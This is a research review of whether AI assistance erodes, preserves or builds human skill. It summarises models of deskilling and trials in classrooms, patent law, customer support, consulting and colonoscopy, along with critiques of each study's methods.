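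The manager's choice changes if the AI is unavailable often enough. If the worker has to manage without it for a share *p* of the time in month 12, because of an outage, a confidential case or a task the tool cannot do, expected output is 80(1 − *p*) + 26*p* = 80 − 54*p* with the answer tool and 77(1 − *p*) + 62*p* = 77 − 15*p* with the hint tool. These are equal when 3 = 39*p*, so the worker with the hint tool produces more if the AI is unavailable more than about 7.7 per cent of the time, or about one working day in thirteen.

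That threshold applies to someone who has already used the tool for a year. If the AI were unavailable for the same share *p* of every month, and this did not affect how fast skill changed, expected output over the year would be 960 − 516*p* with the answer tool and 858 − 180*p* with the hint tool. The break-even would be about 30 per cent, because the answer tool has a large lead in the early months, when the workers' skills have barely diverged. A company that expects its staff to leave within a year could therefore reasonably choose the answer tool even if the AI were unavailable often enough to make that tool a poor choice for the staff.

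The time horizon matters even if the AI never fails. On the same assumptions, the hint tool's monthly output reaches 80 in month 15, and its running total catches up in month 29. By then, the skill of the worker using it would have grown to 79, while the other worker's would have reached zero in month 25. Skills are unlikely to keep changing at a constant rate for that long. If the hint tool's user stopped improving at 62, monthly output would stay at 77 and the running total would never catch up.

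Three other assumptions do most of the work:

- **The answer tool's output does not depend on its user's skill.** If the worker had to catch the tool's mistakes, output would fall as skill fell, and the manager would eventually see the loss in the ordinary figures.
- **Using the answer tool erodes skill.** If the worker's skill stayed at 50, the gap in unaided skill after a year would be 12 points instead of 36, and the month-12 break-even would rise to 20 per cent.
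- **Hints add only 15 units.** If they added 24, the hint tool would produce 966 over the year, and the manager would choose it on output alone.

The two measures also don't conflict if the AI is always available and the worker has no other use for the skill, leaving aside whether losing a skill matters in itself.

### Published models of skill under AI use

Published models relax several of these assumptions. In Caosun and Aral's model, with the same settings as in the earlier example, adoption is worthwhile once the tool's own productivity *a* exceeds 0.75, but long-run output stays below its level without AI until *a* reaches 1.25. Above 1.25, the tool adds enough to outweigh the lost skill permanently. The earlier example used *a* = 1, which is between the two thresholds.

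The model also covers tools that contribute more as the user's expertise grows. In one such case, a manager planning for three years sets AI use at 26 per cent, whereas a worker planning for ten years would choose 14 per cent. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 of its potential under the manager's policy and at 0.86 under the worker's own. When a tool instead helps novices much more than experts, the workforce in the model can split permanently, with experienced people reaching their full potential and beginners losing all their skill. This split is most likely where expertise takes a long time to build.

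Workers may also respond to better AI by trying less hard. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers who choose how much effort to make and who build skill through that effort. At any fixed level of skill, more help from a reliable AI does not reduce output. But workers who get more help make less effort, so over time more of them end up with low skill, and average output can fall. A short trial would show only the benefit, because skill would not have time to change. Aouad and colleagues also find that average output can fall without any loss of skill. If the AI fails unpredictably, improving its good answers without making failures rarer can lead workers to cut their effort by more than the better answers make up for.

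The worked model treats the AI's availability and the worker's loss of skill as independent. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) links the two, because more reliable AI makes human skill less necessary but also removes occasions to practise it. Let *f* be the share of cases in which the AI fails. If skill grows and erodes at equal rates, balancing the learning and erosion terms in the paper's model shows that a worker below its benchmark must stay engaged in a share 1/(1 + *f*) of the work to keep the same skill. That is 83 per cent when the AI fails in a fifth of cases and 95 per cent when it fails in a twentieth. A lower failure rate therefore shifts the break-even comparison in favour of the answer tool, but it also makes each remaining failure harder for staff to handle.

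Whether people can recover a lost skill depends on how quickly they relearn it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members tend to copy more successful peers. Fully skilled work without AI is worth 1, and AI-assisted work is worth *b*, whatever the user's skill. In the simplest version, experts take up AI only if *b* exceeds 1. Once everyone has lost their skill, though, the population returns to independent work only if *b* falls below 0.32, because anyone who gives up AI does poorly until they have relearned. If people relearn twice as fast, this second threshold rises to 0.49. Faster skill erosion changes neither threshold, but it makes it easier for a population to tip into dependence.

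Lambiotte then adds some random experimentation and raises *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 for a limited time, as a period of low prices might. If the boost lasts about 16 time units (16 weeks if people reconsider their use of AI weekly), most of the population keeps using AI after *b* returns to 0.6. Everyone who switched during the boost had good reason to, yet most people end up getting 0.6 when skilled independent work would give them up to 1.

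The loss may also fall on people other than the user. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model in which people who work out an answer for themselves also add to a shared stock of knowledge. When AI supplies the answer instead, they add nothing, so the stock shrinks, and eventually the AI that draws on it becomes less reliable. In the model, this collapse happens only if people sharply reduce their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs.

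All these models assume some link between relying on AI and losing skill or knowledge. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) also fits its forgetting rate to data on skill loss in four fields, with values from 0.002 to 0.047. It presents this range as a 25-fold difference between fields, but the lowest rate is per month and the highest is per session, so they are not directly comparable. Fitting a separate rate to each field is also a weak test of the model, because the data were chosen for showing a decline.

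*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which AI can either strengthen or weaken people's cognitive abilities. The model tracks fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) and crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill), each of which supports the other. In one set of scenarios, AI directly weakens fluid reasoning but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the proportional benefit is smaller than the proportional harm, both abilities decline. If it is between 1 and 1.89 times as large, knowledge rises while reasoning falls, and above 1.89 times both rise.

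In other scenarios, AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge so much that both abilities no longer have a stable level and keep falling. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question". They varied the strength of AI's effects instead of estimating it, and they know of no multi-year record of people's cognition under sustained AI use that would allow an estimate.

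## Do people learn less when AI helps them practise?

Experiments are needed to show whether people who lean on AI end up with less skill. Psychologists had reason to expect this before chatbots existed, because how well people do during practice is a poor guide to what they retain. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed research on this gap in *Learning versus Performance*. They call what people can do during or just after practice "performance" and lasting changes "learning", and conclude that either can improve without the other. For example, people who reread a passage often recall more of it a few minutes later than people who spent the time testing themselves, but less of it after a week. Spreading practice over several days, or mixing different kinds of problem, also tends to cause more errors during practice and better results later.

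Elizabeth and Robert Bjork (2011) call obstacles that help people learn "desirable difficulties". An obstacle is desirable only if the learner can overcome it, so an AI assistant could help or harm learning. An explanation can get a pupil moving again when they are stuck and learning nothing, but a finished answer may remove the effort they would have learned from. Both kinds of help raise practice scores, so researchers have to test people without the AI to find out whether they learned.

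### Trials that took the AI away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial of this kind, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and they then sat a closed-book exam with closely matching problems.

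The researchers varied only how the classes practised. Some classes had their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also contained the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, which teachers had written. In the table, each tool's score is the average score of the pupils without AI plus the tool's estimated effect.

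| Score out of 100 | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised with a textbook and no AI, a difference of 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor made no detectable difference to exam scores, and the estimate is precise enough that a gain of more than about 2 points is unlikely.

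These results support the divergence claim only in part. A school that relied on practice scores would have wrongly chosen GPT Base over no AI, but it would have rightly chosen GPT Tutor over GPT Base, because GPT Tutor did better both in practice and on the exam. The practice also counted towards pupils' grades, which gave them a reason to copy answers.

The pupils misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better than they would have without it.

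Liu and colleagues found losses in three trials with a total of 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had been given the AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the others.

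Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI who were weak at maths could pass that test by asking it for answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26 per cent of the people without AI and only 3 per cent of those with it. The people left in the no-AI group were therefore probably already better at fractions than those left in the AI group.

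The second trial fixed this by testing everyone briefly before the AI appeared, and the researchers then excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. A third trial, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap of 76 against 89 per cent, but its analysis included only 168 people.

Liu and colleagues also argue that AI reduces persistence, which they measured by how often people skipped a problem. In the first and third trials, people whose AI had been taken away skipped more often than the comparison group. In the second and largest trial, they skipped 10 per cent of problems and the comparison group skipped 7 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The evidence on persistence is therefore weaker than the evidence on scores. Participants' pay also did not depend on correct answers, so they had little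 reason to keep trying and might behave differently in an exam or a job.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new for work, rather than a skill like fractions that most adults once learned. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

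The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points instead of 17. The effect is 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI users were only slightly faster, averaging about 23 minutes against 25, a difference within the range of chance, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the others ran out of time.

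In two early pilots of the study, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. METR's second trial of developers had the same problem. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

In the two largest trials, the one in the Turkish school and Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the loss was about 0.2 standard deviations. That is slightly less than the 0.25 in the invented insurance example. All these losses are relative to people who practised unaided, so they show weaker learning or rehearsal, not deskilling.

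### Who does the thinking

GPT Base was often wrong, but its mistakes probably do not explain the lower exam scores. When the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, only 51 per cent of its replies were correct. On problems where it made more errors of reasoning, pupils did worse in practice but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues infer that pupils mostly copied the answers without following them, so wrong reasoning did not mislead them later. The chat records fit this explanation, since pupils with GPT Base usually just asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor increasingly asked for help or attempted the problem themselves over the four sessions.

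This matters for newer models, which make far fewer mistakes in school maths. If students learned less because they copied answers, a more accurate chatbot would raise their practice scores further without protecting their learning. Liu and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, since their assistant had the correct solutions and unaided scores still fell. The Turkish trial can't show how much of GPT Tutor's advantage came from giving hints and how much from being accurate, because the two tools differed in both.

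In their second trial, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. The 61 per cent who mainly wanted answers went on to solve 65 per cent of the final problems, while the 27 per cent who wanted hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent solved by the group without AI. These groups had done similarly well on the pretest. However, people chose how to use the tool, so these results do not establish that hints are safe and answers are not. The remaining 12 per cent, who reported not using the AI at all, had practised unaided like the group without AI, yet they solved 89 per cent of the final problems. People who turn down available help are probably keener or more able in ways that the three easy pretest questions did not detect, and people who ask for hints may be too.

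Shen and Tamkin's recordings show the same choice in more detail. Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the programmers who had AI into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
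| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the exact scores mean little. Still, the two people with the highest average took finished code first and then questioned the assistant until they understood it, so receiving an answer does not have to prevent learning. The slowest group, who kept returning to the assistant to fix things, also scored lowest, which shows that spending time on a task does not guarantee learning from it. The gap between people with and without AI was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The people without AI had met more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone.

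Researchers can study reliance more cleanly by penalising some people less than others for using help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved ordering six objects from five clues. For 20 minutes, some participants could ask a simulated AI for the correct position of one object at a time. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point. On average, people made twice as many requests with the lower penalty.

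Everyone then solved puzzles alone. Compared with the start, people who had never had AI were correctly placing 1.95 more objects per minute, those who had had expensive help 1.66 more, and those who had had cheap help 1.32 more. This order would be expected if help displaces learning, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help is significant only on a lenient test (one-sided, at the 10 per cent level). By the end, the groups were also equally accurate, and the people who had had cheap help were only slower. About 40 per cent of those who could ask for help never did, which would have diluted any effect.

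Wu and colleagues put more weight on when people asked for help. People who spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle before asking improved more, whereas the number of requests was unrelated to improvement once the researchers adjusted for initial ability. This fits the idea that skill depends on the work people do themselves. But it is again a correlation, and it would also appear if quicker learners needed help later.

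When people choose how to use AI, many may do little of the work themselves. According to an Anthropic report cited by FutureEd, an education think tank, many college students appear to use the company's chatbot, Claude, to get answers.

### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

Other trials found that people did better on later work after practising with AI. Most of these trials tested systems designed for teaching.

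The largest study, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), involved more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. In March 2026 the pupils spent a maths lesson on a practice platform with short videos, exercises, feedback and worked solutions. Half also had an AI tutor designed to guide them without giving direct answers. Some pupils in each group had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. This rule makes copying less useful, because pupils still have to solve the next question. About a week later, everyone took a short test on the topic they had practised and on one they had not.

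Among pupils who had to get three answers in a row right, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the test question for the first exercise they practised. They did no better on the corresponding question from the other topic, which suggests that the gain came from the practice. The result is only marginally significant and is the most favourable of several comparisons, so chance may have contributed. The gain is also small, though about as large as the effect of practising the topic at all. The three-in-a-row rule without AI produced no clear gain.

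The tool had mixed results on the ordinary measures of practice. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and completed about one question fewer in the first exercise, so a school that counted finished questions might have dropped it. But they answered more of their attempted questions correctly. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right, though they took longer to do so.

Results for LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, were more favourable. In an exploratory trial with 165 students, some received fixed, prewritten hints. Others chatted with a tutor, which in each session was either a person or LearnLM with a person checking its messages. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, students who had worked with LearnLM succeeded 66 per cent of the time on later, harder topics, compared with 61 per cent after human tutoring and 56 per cent after fixed hints.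 With so few students, the five-point lead over human tutors is uncertain. Supervisors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with few or no changes and rewrote or rejected the rest, so the trial did not test LearnLM on its own.

AI can also improve teaching without talking to the pupil. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies for human tutors to use as they work. Pupils whose tutors had it were more likely to master their maths topics, and the largest gains were among pupils of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

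People can learn even from worked solutions. In a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 learners practised maths with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17 per cent with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85 per cent with none. The gains from ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help did not differ significantly.

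The comparison group explains part of the contrast with the Turkish trial. Pardos and Bhandari compared AI help with no help, and a pupil with no help may stay stuck. The Turkish pupils without AI had textbooks, notes and a teacher's worked examples. In Liu and colleagues' fraction trials, people without AI saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong. When practice already includes good feedback, an AI tool can add less and can displace more useful help. Oreopoulos and colleagues' small gain is therefore more impressive than its size suggests, because their comparison group used the same platform without the AI.

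Some trials compare AI tools only with each other. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that a structured learning system beat a plain assistant by 0.56 standard deviations on learning measured immediately afterwards, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 1.05. It beat a language model told to act as a teacher by 0.34, a difference that could be due to chance. These results suggest that design matters, but a tool can beat a plain chatbot and still teach no more than a textbook, as GPT Tutor did.

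### When help arrives

The AI tutor in Tennessee had its clearest effect after pupils made mistakes, when they had already tried the problem and had a specific error to understand. GPT Base and the assistant in Liu and colleagues' trials would help learners before they had attempted anything, and many users asked for the answer. GPT Tutor had instructions to ask pupils for their work so far before helping. Wu and colleagues' finding about time spent before the first request also fits this pattern.

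However, none of these trials gave people the same help at different times. Help that came later tended to be hints, while immediate help tended to be answers, so the effect of timing can't be separated from the effect of the kind of help. A trial could separate them by offering everyone full solutions but requiring half of the participants to enter an attempt first.

AI help may also be more useful early in a topic than later. Gregory Kestin, whose trial of an AI tutor in college physics had positive results, thinks AI is good at introducing new material because this takes little knowledge of the individual student. In an article by Barshay for the Hechinger Report, Kestin described promising signs for basic homework problems but not for advanced ones, where a human tutor can use what they know about the student.

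### How soon people are tested

Nearly all the trials that found losses tested people within minutes of removing the AI. Research on desirable difficulties suggests that such early tests could understate the loss. If easy practice looks best on an immediate test and worst a week later, chatbot users might fall further behind with time, and GPT Tutor's neutral result might not last.

An immediate test could also exaggerate the harm to learning, because people who have just lost a tool may need a few minutes to adjust, or may be tired or annoyed. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested people both before and after each use of AI, so their data bear on this. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session they rated four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot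 that argued for the correct answer, rated them again, and then judged new items alone.

The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items participants discussed with it. On new items immediately afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session, with almost all of the decline coming from fake items. But accuracy at the start of each session, before participants used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the same period, which could be due to chance. If the chatbot had caused a lasting loss of skill, these opening ratings should have shown it more clearly. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue caused at least part of the 15.3-point drop.

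The study had no group that judged the news without AI for four weeks, so the 15.3-point decline may have another cause, such as harder items or boredom with the task. Only 67 of the 105 recruits remained in the analysis. The study is better evidence that the conversations taught nothing lasting than that they did harm. By the end, 18 of the 67 participants had gone from doubting the chatbot to trusting it, and some of them said it had taught them to spot fakes.

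When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to judge fake items slightly less accurately during the conversation but more accurately afterwards, so these conversations may have taught them more. Desirable difficulties would produce this pattern, but Rani and colleagues examined 21 conversational strategies, and with so many comparisons a few will look meaningful by chance.

Delayed tests are rarer and have not settled the question. The Tennessee pupils' small gain was still visible after a week. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework showed lasting losses. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between shorter and longer interventions, or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. But the length of an intervention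 does not show how long researchers waited before testing, since a semester-long study can still end with a test on the day of the last lesson.

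## What happens to skill at work over weeks and months?

The trials that found weaker learning mostly gave people AI for minutes or hours. An employee may use it every working day for years, so both losses and gains could be larger. Periods that long are hard to study because employers dislike withholding a useful tool from some of their staff, and few jobs formally test workers' skills.

### Patent lawyers after three months

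Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms for three months. A patent's claims define what it protects, and lawyers usually practise for years under supervision before they can write claims that hold up in court.

The firms all handle patent work for Google, which ran the trial. Within each firm, the researchers randomly gave about two-thirds of the lawyers InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool. It could rewrite a passage, insert new text, comment on a draft as an editor or a patent expert might, and look for inconsistencies. The 90 lawyers with InFlow could use it in their daily work, while the other 43 kept their usual legal software and got InFlow after the trial.

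After about 10 days, the lawyers drafted part of a patent from notes and drawings for a fictional invention. After about 90 days, they did the same for a harder one. At the end, everyone also corrected a flawed draft without using AI. This task imitated how patent lawyers check each other's work for mistakes, such as a "must" or an "essential" that needlessly narrows a claim. Two lawyers from an outside firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had used the tool.

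The table shows how many lawyers completed each task. The counts come from *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the trial. The figures for senior lawyers, those with at least seven years of experience, are calculated from these counts by subtraction.

| Task | With InFlow | Without | Effect of InFlow, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft at 10 days, InFlow allowed | 70 | 35 | +0.34 |
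| Draft at 90 days, InFlow allowed | 67 | 31 | +0.38 |
| Review at 90 days without AI, seniors | 45 | 22 | +0.45 |
| Review at 90 days without AI, juniors | 17 | 7 | No average gain |

InFlow improved the juniors' drafts more than the seniors', so a firm that looked only at drafts would have concluded that juniors benefited more. On the unaided review, seniors who had used InFlow did better than seniors who had not. Juniors who had used it scored no higher on average than juniors who had not, although Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* notes that more of their scores were strong and more were weak.

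As in the classroom trials, "no gain" is relative to people who worked without the tool, so the juniors may still have learned something in three months. The trial's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), had lawyers review drafts at both the start and the end, which would have shown how much each person improved. In the actual trial, the unaided review came only at the end.

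The comparison group also had only seven juniors. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between groups of 17 and 7 people has a standard error of √(1/17 + 1/7), or about 0.45, which is as large as the effect among seniors. The trial might therefore have missed a gain or loss among juniors as large as the seniors' gain. The same rough calculation gives a standard error of 0.26 for the seniors and 0.52 for the gap between seniors and juniors. Adjusting for firm and experience could reduce these errors somewhat, but the evidence that AI teaches seniors and not juniors would still be weak. The evidence for a wider spread in the juniors' scores is also weak, because seven people are too few to show how widely juniors without the tool normally vary.

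Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the unaided review, 69 per cent of those with InFlow and 67 per cent of those without. The similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may have left each group. If juniors who struggled with the work were more likely to give up without AI, for example, those remaining in the comparison group would be unusually strong, which would hide a benefit from InFlow. Recruitment had also fallen well short of the planned maximum of 350. The plan made the InFlow group twice as large as the other, partly to help Google gain users for the product. An equal split would have made the results slightly more precise, but recruiting more juniors would have helped far more.

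The test may also have favoured seniors, because reviewing drafts is closer to their usual work than to a junior's. Nobody tested whether juniors who had used InFlow could write a better draft without it. The flawed draft was AI-generated, and lawyers who had spent three months correcting AI-generated prose may have learned to recognise its typical mistakes, which is a useful skill but narrower than legal judgement.

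Google supplied the tool, and its lawyers helped write the scoring criteria. Google also paid the trial's direct costs and employs all six of Autor's co-authors, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. Autor is an economist at MIT and a visiting fellow at Google. Outsiders scored the work blind, which limits how far these ties could have influenced the results, and a company that makes writing tools probably wouldn't have wanted the result among juniors. The gains in assisted drafting deserve an independent repeat because they are more favorable to Google. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that the trial covered one custom tool and that three months is too short to show what happens over a career.

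In written answers to Lichtenberg, Autor sums up AI as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He thinks only lawyers who already had a sound mental model of the work could use the tool to improve it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), which followed 20 professionals, offers some support for this. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often delegated the work, pasted in the result and checked it superficially. The ways of working that preserved people's understanding also tended to leave less of the task finished, so a manager who rewards completed work could be discouraging the habits that juniors need. Because the study had only 20 participants, who chose their own methods, it can suggest an explanation for the patent result but can't confirm it.

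### Support agents when the AI goes down

Results for beginners were more hopeful in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat. A company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more issues per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months.

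That comparison can't show whether the newer agents had learned faster or were only relying on good suggestions. But the software sometimes failed, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that during these outages the agents still handled chats faster than they had before the assistant arrived. The advantage was larger among agents who had used it for longer, as one would expect if they were gradually learning from its suggestions. Part of the gain therefore seems to have come from skills the agents had learned.

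The study is weaker than a randomised trial because when most agents received the assistant depended on the company's rollout, although International Center for Law & Economics (2026) lists it among randomised studies. The researchers compared agents who already had the assistant with agents who were still waiting, so their estimates assume that the two groups' performance would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Outages are also short, so they show that agents could manage for a while without suggestions, but not that they would retain the skill after six months without them. Shorter chats are only a partial measure of how well an agent understands a customer's problem.

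Still, the result is good evidence against the view that ready-made answers always prevent learning. But support work may be unusually well suited to learning from them. Agents see the same problems many times a week, they read each suggestion before sending it, and the customer's reply soon shows whether it worked. The assistant was also trained on the company's past conversations, including those of its best agents, so its suggestions in effect showed newcomers how experts reply to customers. By contrast, a junior patent lawyer writes far fewer documents and may wait years to find out that a claim was badly worded.

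### Consultants working outside their field

A trial with management consultants found neither a lasting gain nor a detectable loss in skill. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked staff at Boston Consulting Group to do data-science work that the firm would normally give to specialists. Most of the consultants had no coding experience.

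Like the patent trial, this experiment randomly assigned access to AI during the work and tested people without it afterwards, but everything happened within hours. One group received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. The other received 20 minutes of training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar public resources. Each person then got two of three 90-minute tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not solve them without human help.

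The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the others in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction, on a scale based on the performance of professional data scientists. Those with ChatGPT who already knew some coding matched the data scientists in coding and statistics. But when everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, the consultants who had used it did no better than the rest.

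Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that strengthens the body only while it is worn. The unaided result supports the comparison, with two reservations. Three hours is very little time to learn data science by any method, so the groups may have scored alike because neither had learned much. The number of participants also fell, from 986 consultants in the trial to 573 counted in the paper's abstract and 487 who submitted work for scoring.

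After the tasks, the consultants who had used ChatGPT for an afternoon were worse than the others at predicting which kinds of problem it could solve, and more overconfident about its abilities. This less prominent finding may matter more to an employer, because a firm that took these consultants' high scores as proof of new expertise might let them supervise work that they could not check.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

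None of these studies shows people losing a skill they once had. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate is a surrogate for the outcome that matters, which is how many patients later develop cancer.

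In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the doctors did some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

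| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients, compared with about 184 expected at the earlier rate. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive and less motivated when they search without it.

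A fall of that size would be serious if AI caused it, but the study's design can't establish that. All four centres adopted the software at about the same time, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and doctors who are rushed or tired find fewer growths. The later patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas in ways that age and sex don't capture.

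The last row of the table strengthens this objection. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although such software has generally increased detection in randomised trials. Lost skill could explain both lower rates only if three months of part-time AI use had reduced these very experienced doctors' detection by more than the software increased it. A heavier workload or a change in patients would lower both rates without any loss of skill.

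Even if AI caused a drop in performance, the doctors may not have lost skill. Doctors who switch between examinations with and without the software may be less vigilant when it is off, and may recover within weeks if it is removed permanently. A better study would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI throughout, give it to the rest, and continue to measure them after removing it. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports related field experiments on cancer diagnosis at a Chinese teaching hospital. The first assigned medical novices to have AI during training, during the diagnostic task, during both or during neither. This design separates AI's effect on learning from its effect on assisted performance, but it can't show the loss of an established skill because the participants were novices.

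If the Polish result at least partly reflects a change in skill, that change is in the opposite direction from the result for senior patent lawyers. One possible reason is that the tools took over different tasks. Colonoscopy software does the searching, the skill that the detection rate measures. InFlow produced text that the lawyers still had to judge, and the final test also required them to judge text. The support agents' assistant regularly showed them the kind of replies they later had to write alone. If this explanation is right, people keep a skill when using the tool exercises it. But the four studies differ in too many other ways to test the idea, and the junior lawyers also had three months of text to judge, which counts against it.

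### Who trains the juniors?

All these studies followed people who already had jobs. Automation could also reduce the supply of experienced staff if employers stop hiring beginners because AI does their work. The number of future experts in an occupation depends on how many people enter it and how much each one learns, and the evidence on entry is larger in scale than the evidence on learning.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for shocks that affected whole firms. Employment among experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting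 workers.

This evidence is about jobs, not skill. It is also observational, so something else that affected young people in those occupations could explain part of the fall. And it can't show what happened to the people who weren't hired, some of whom may be building expertise in another field.

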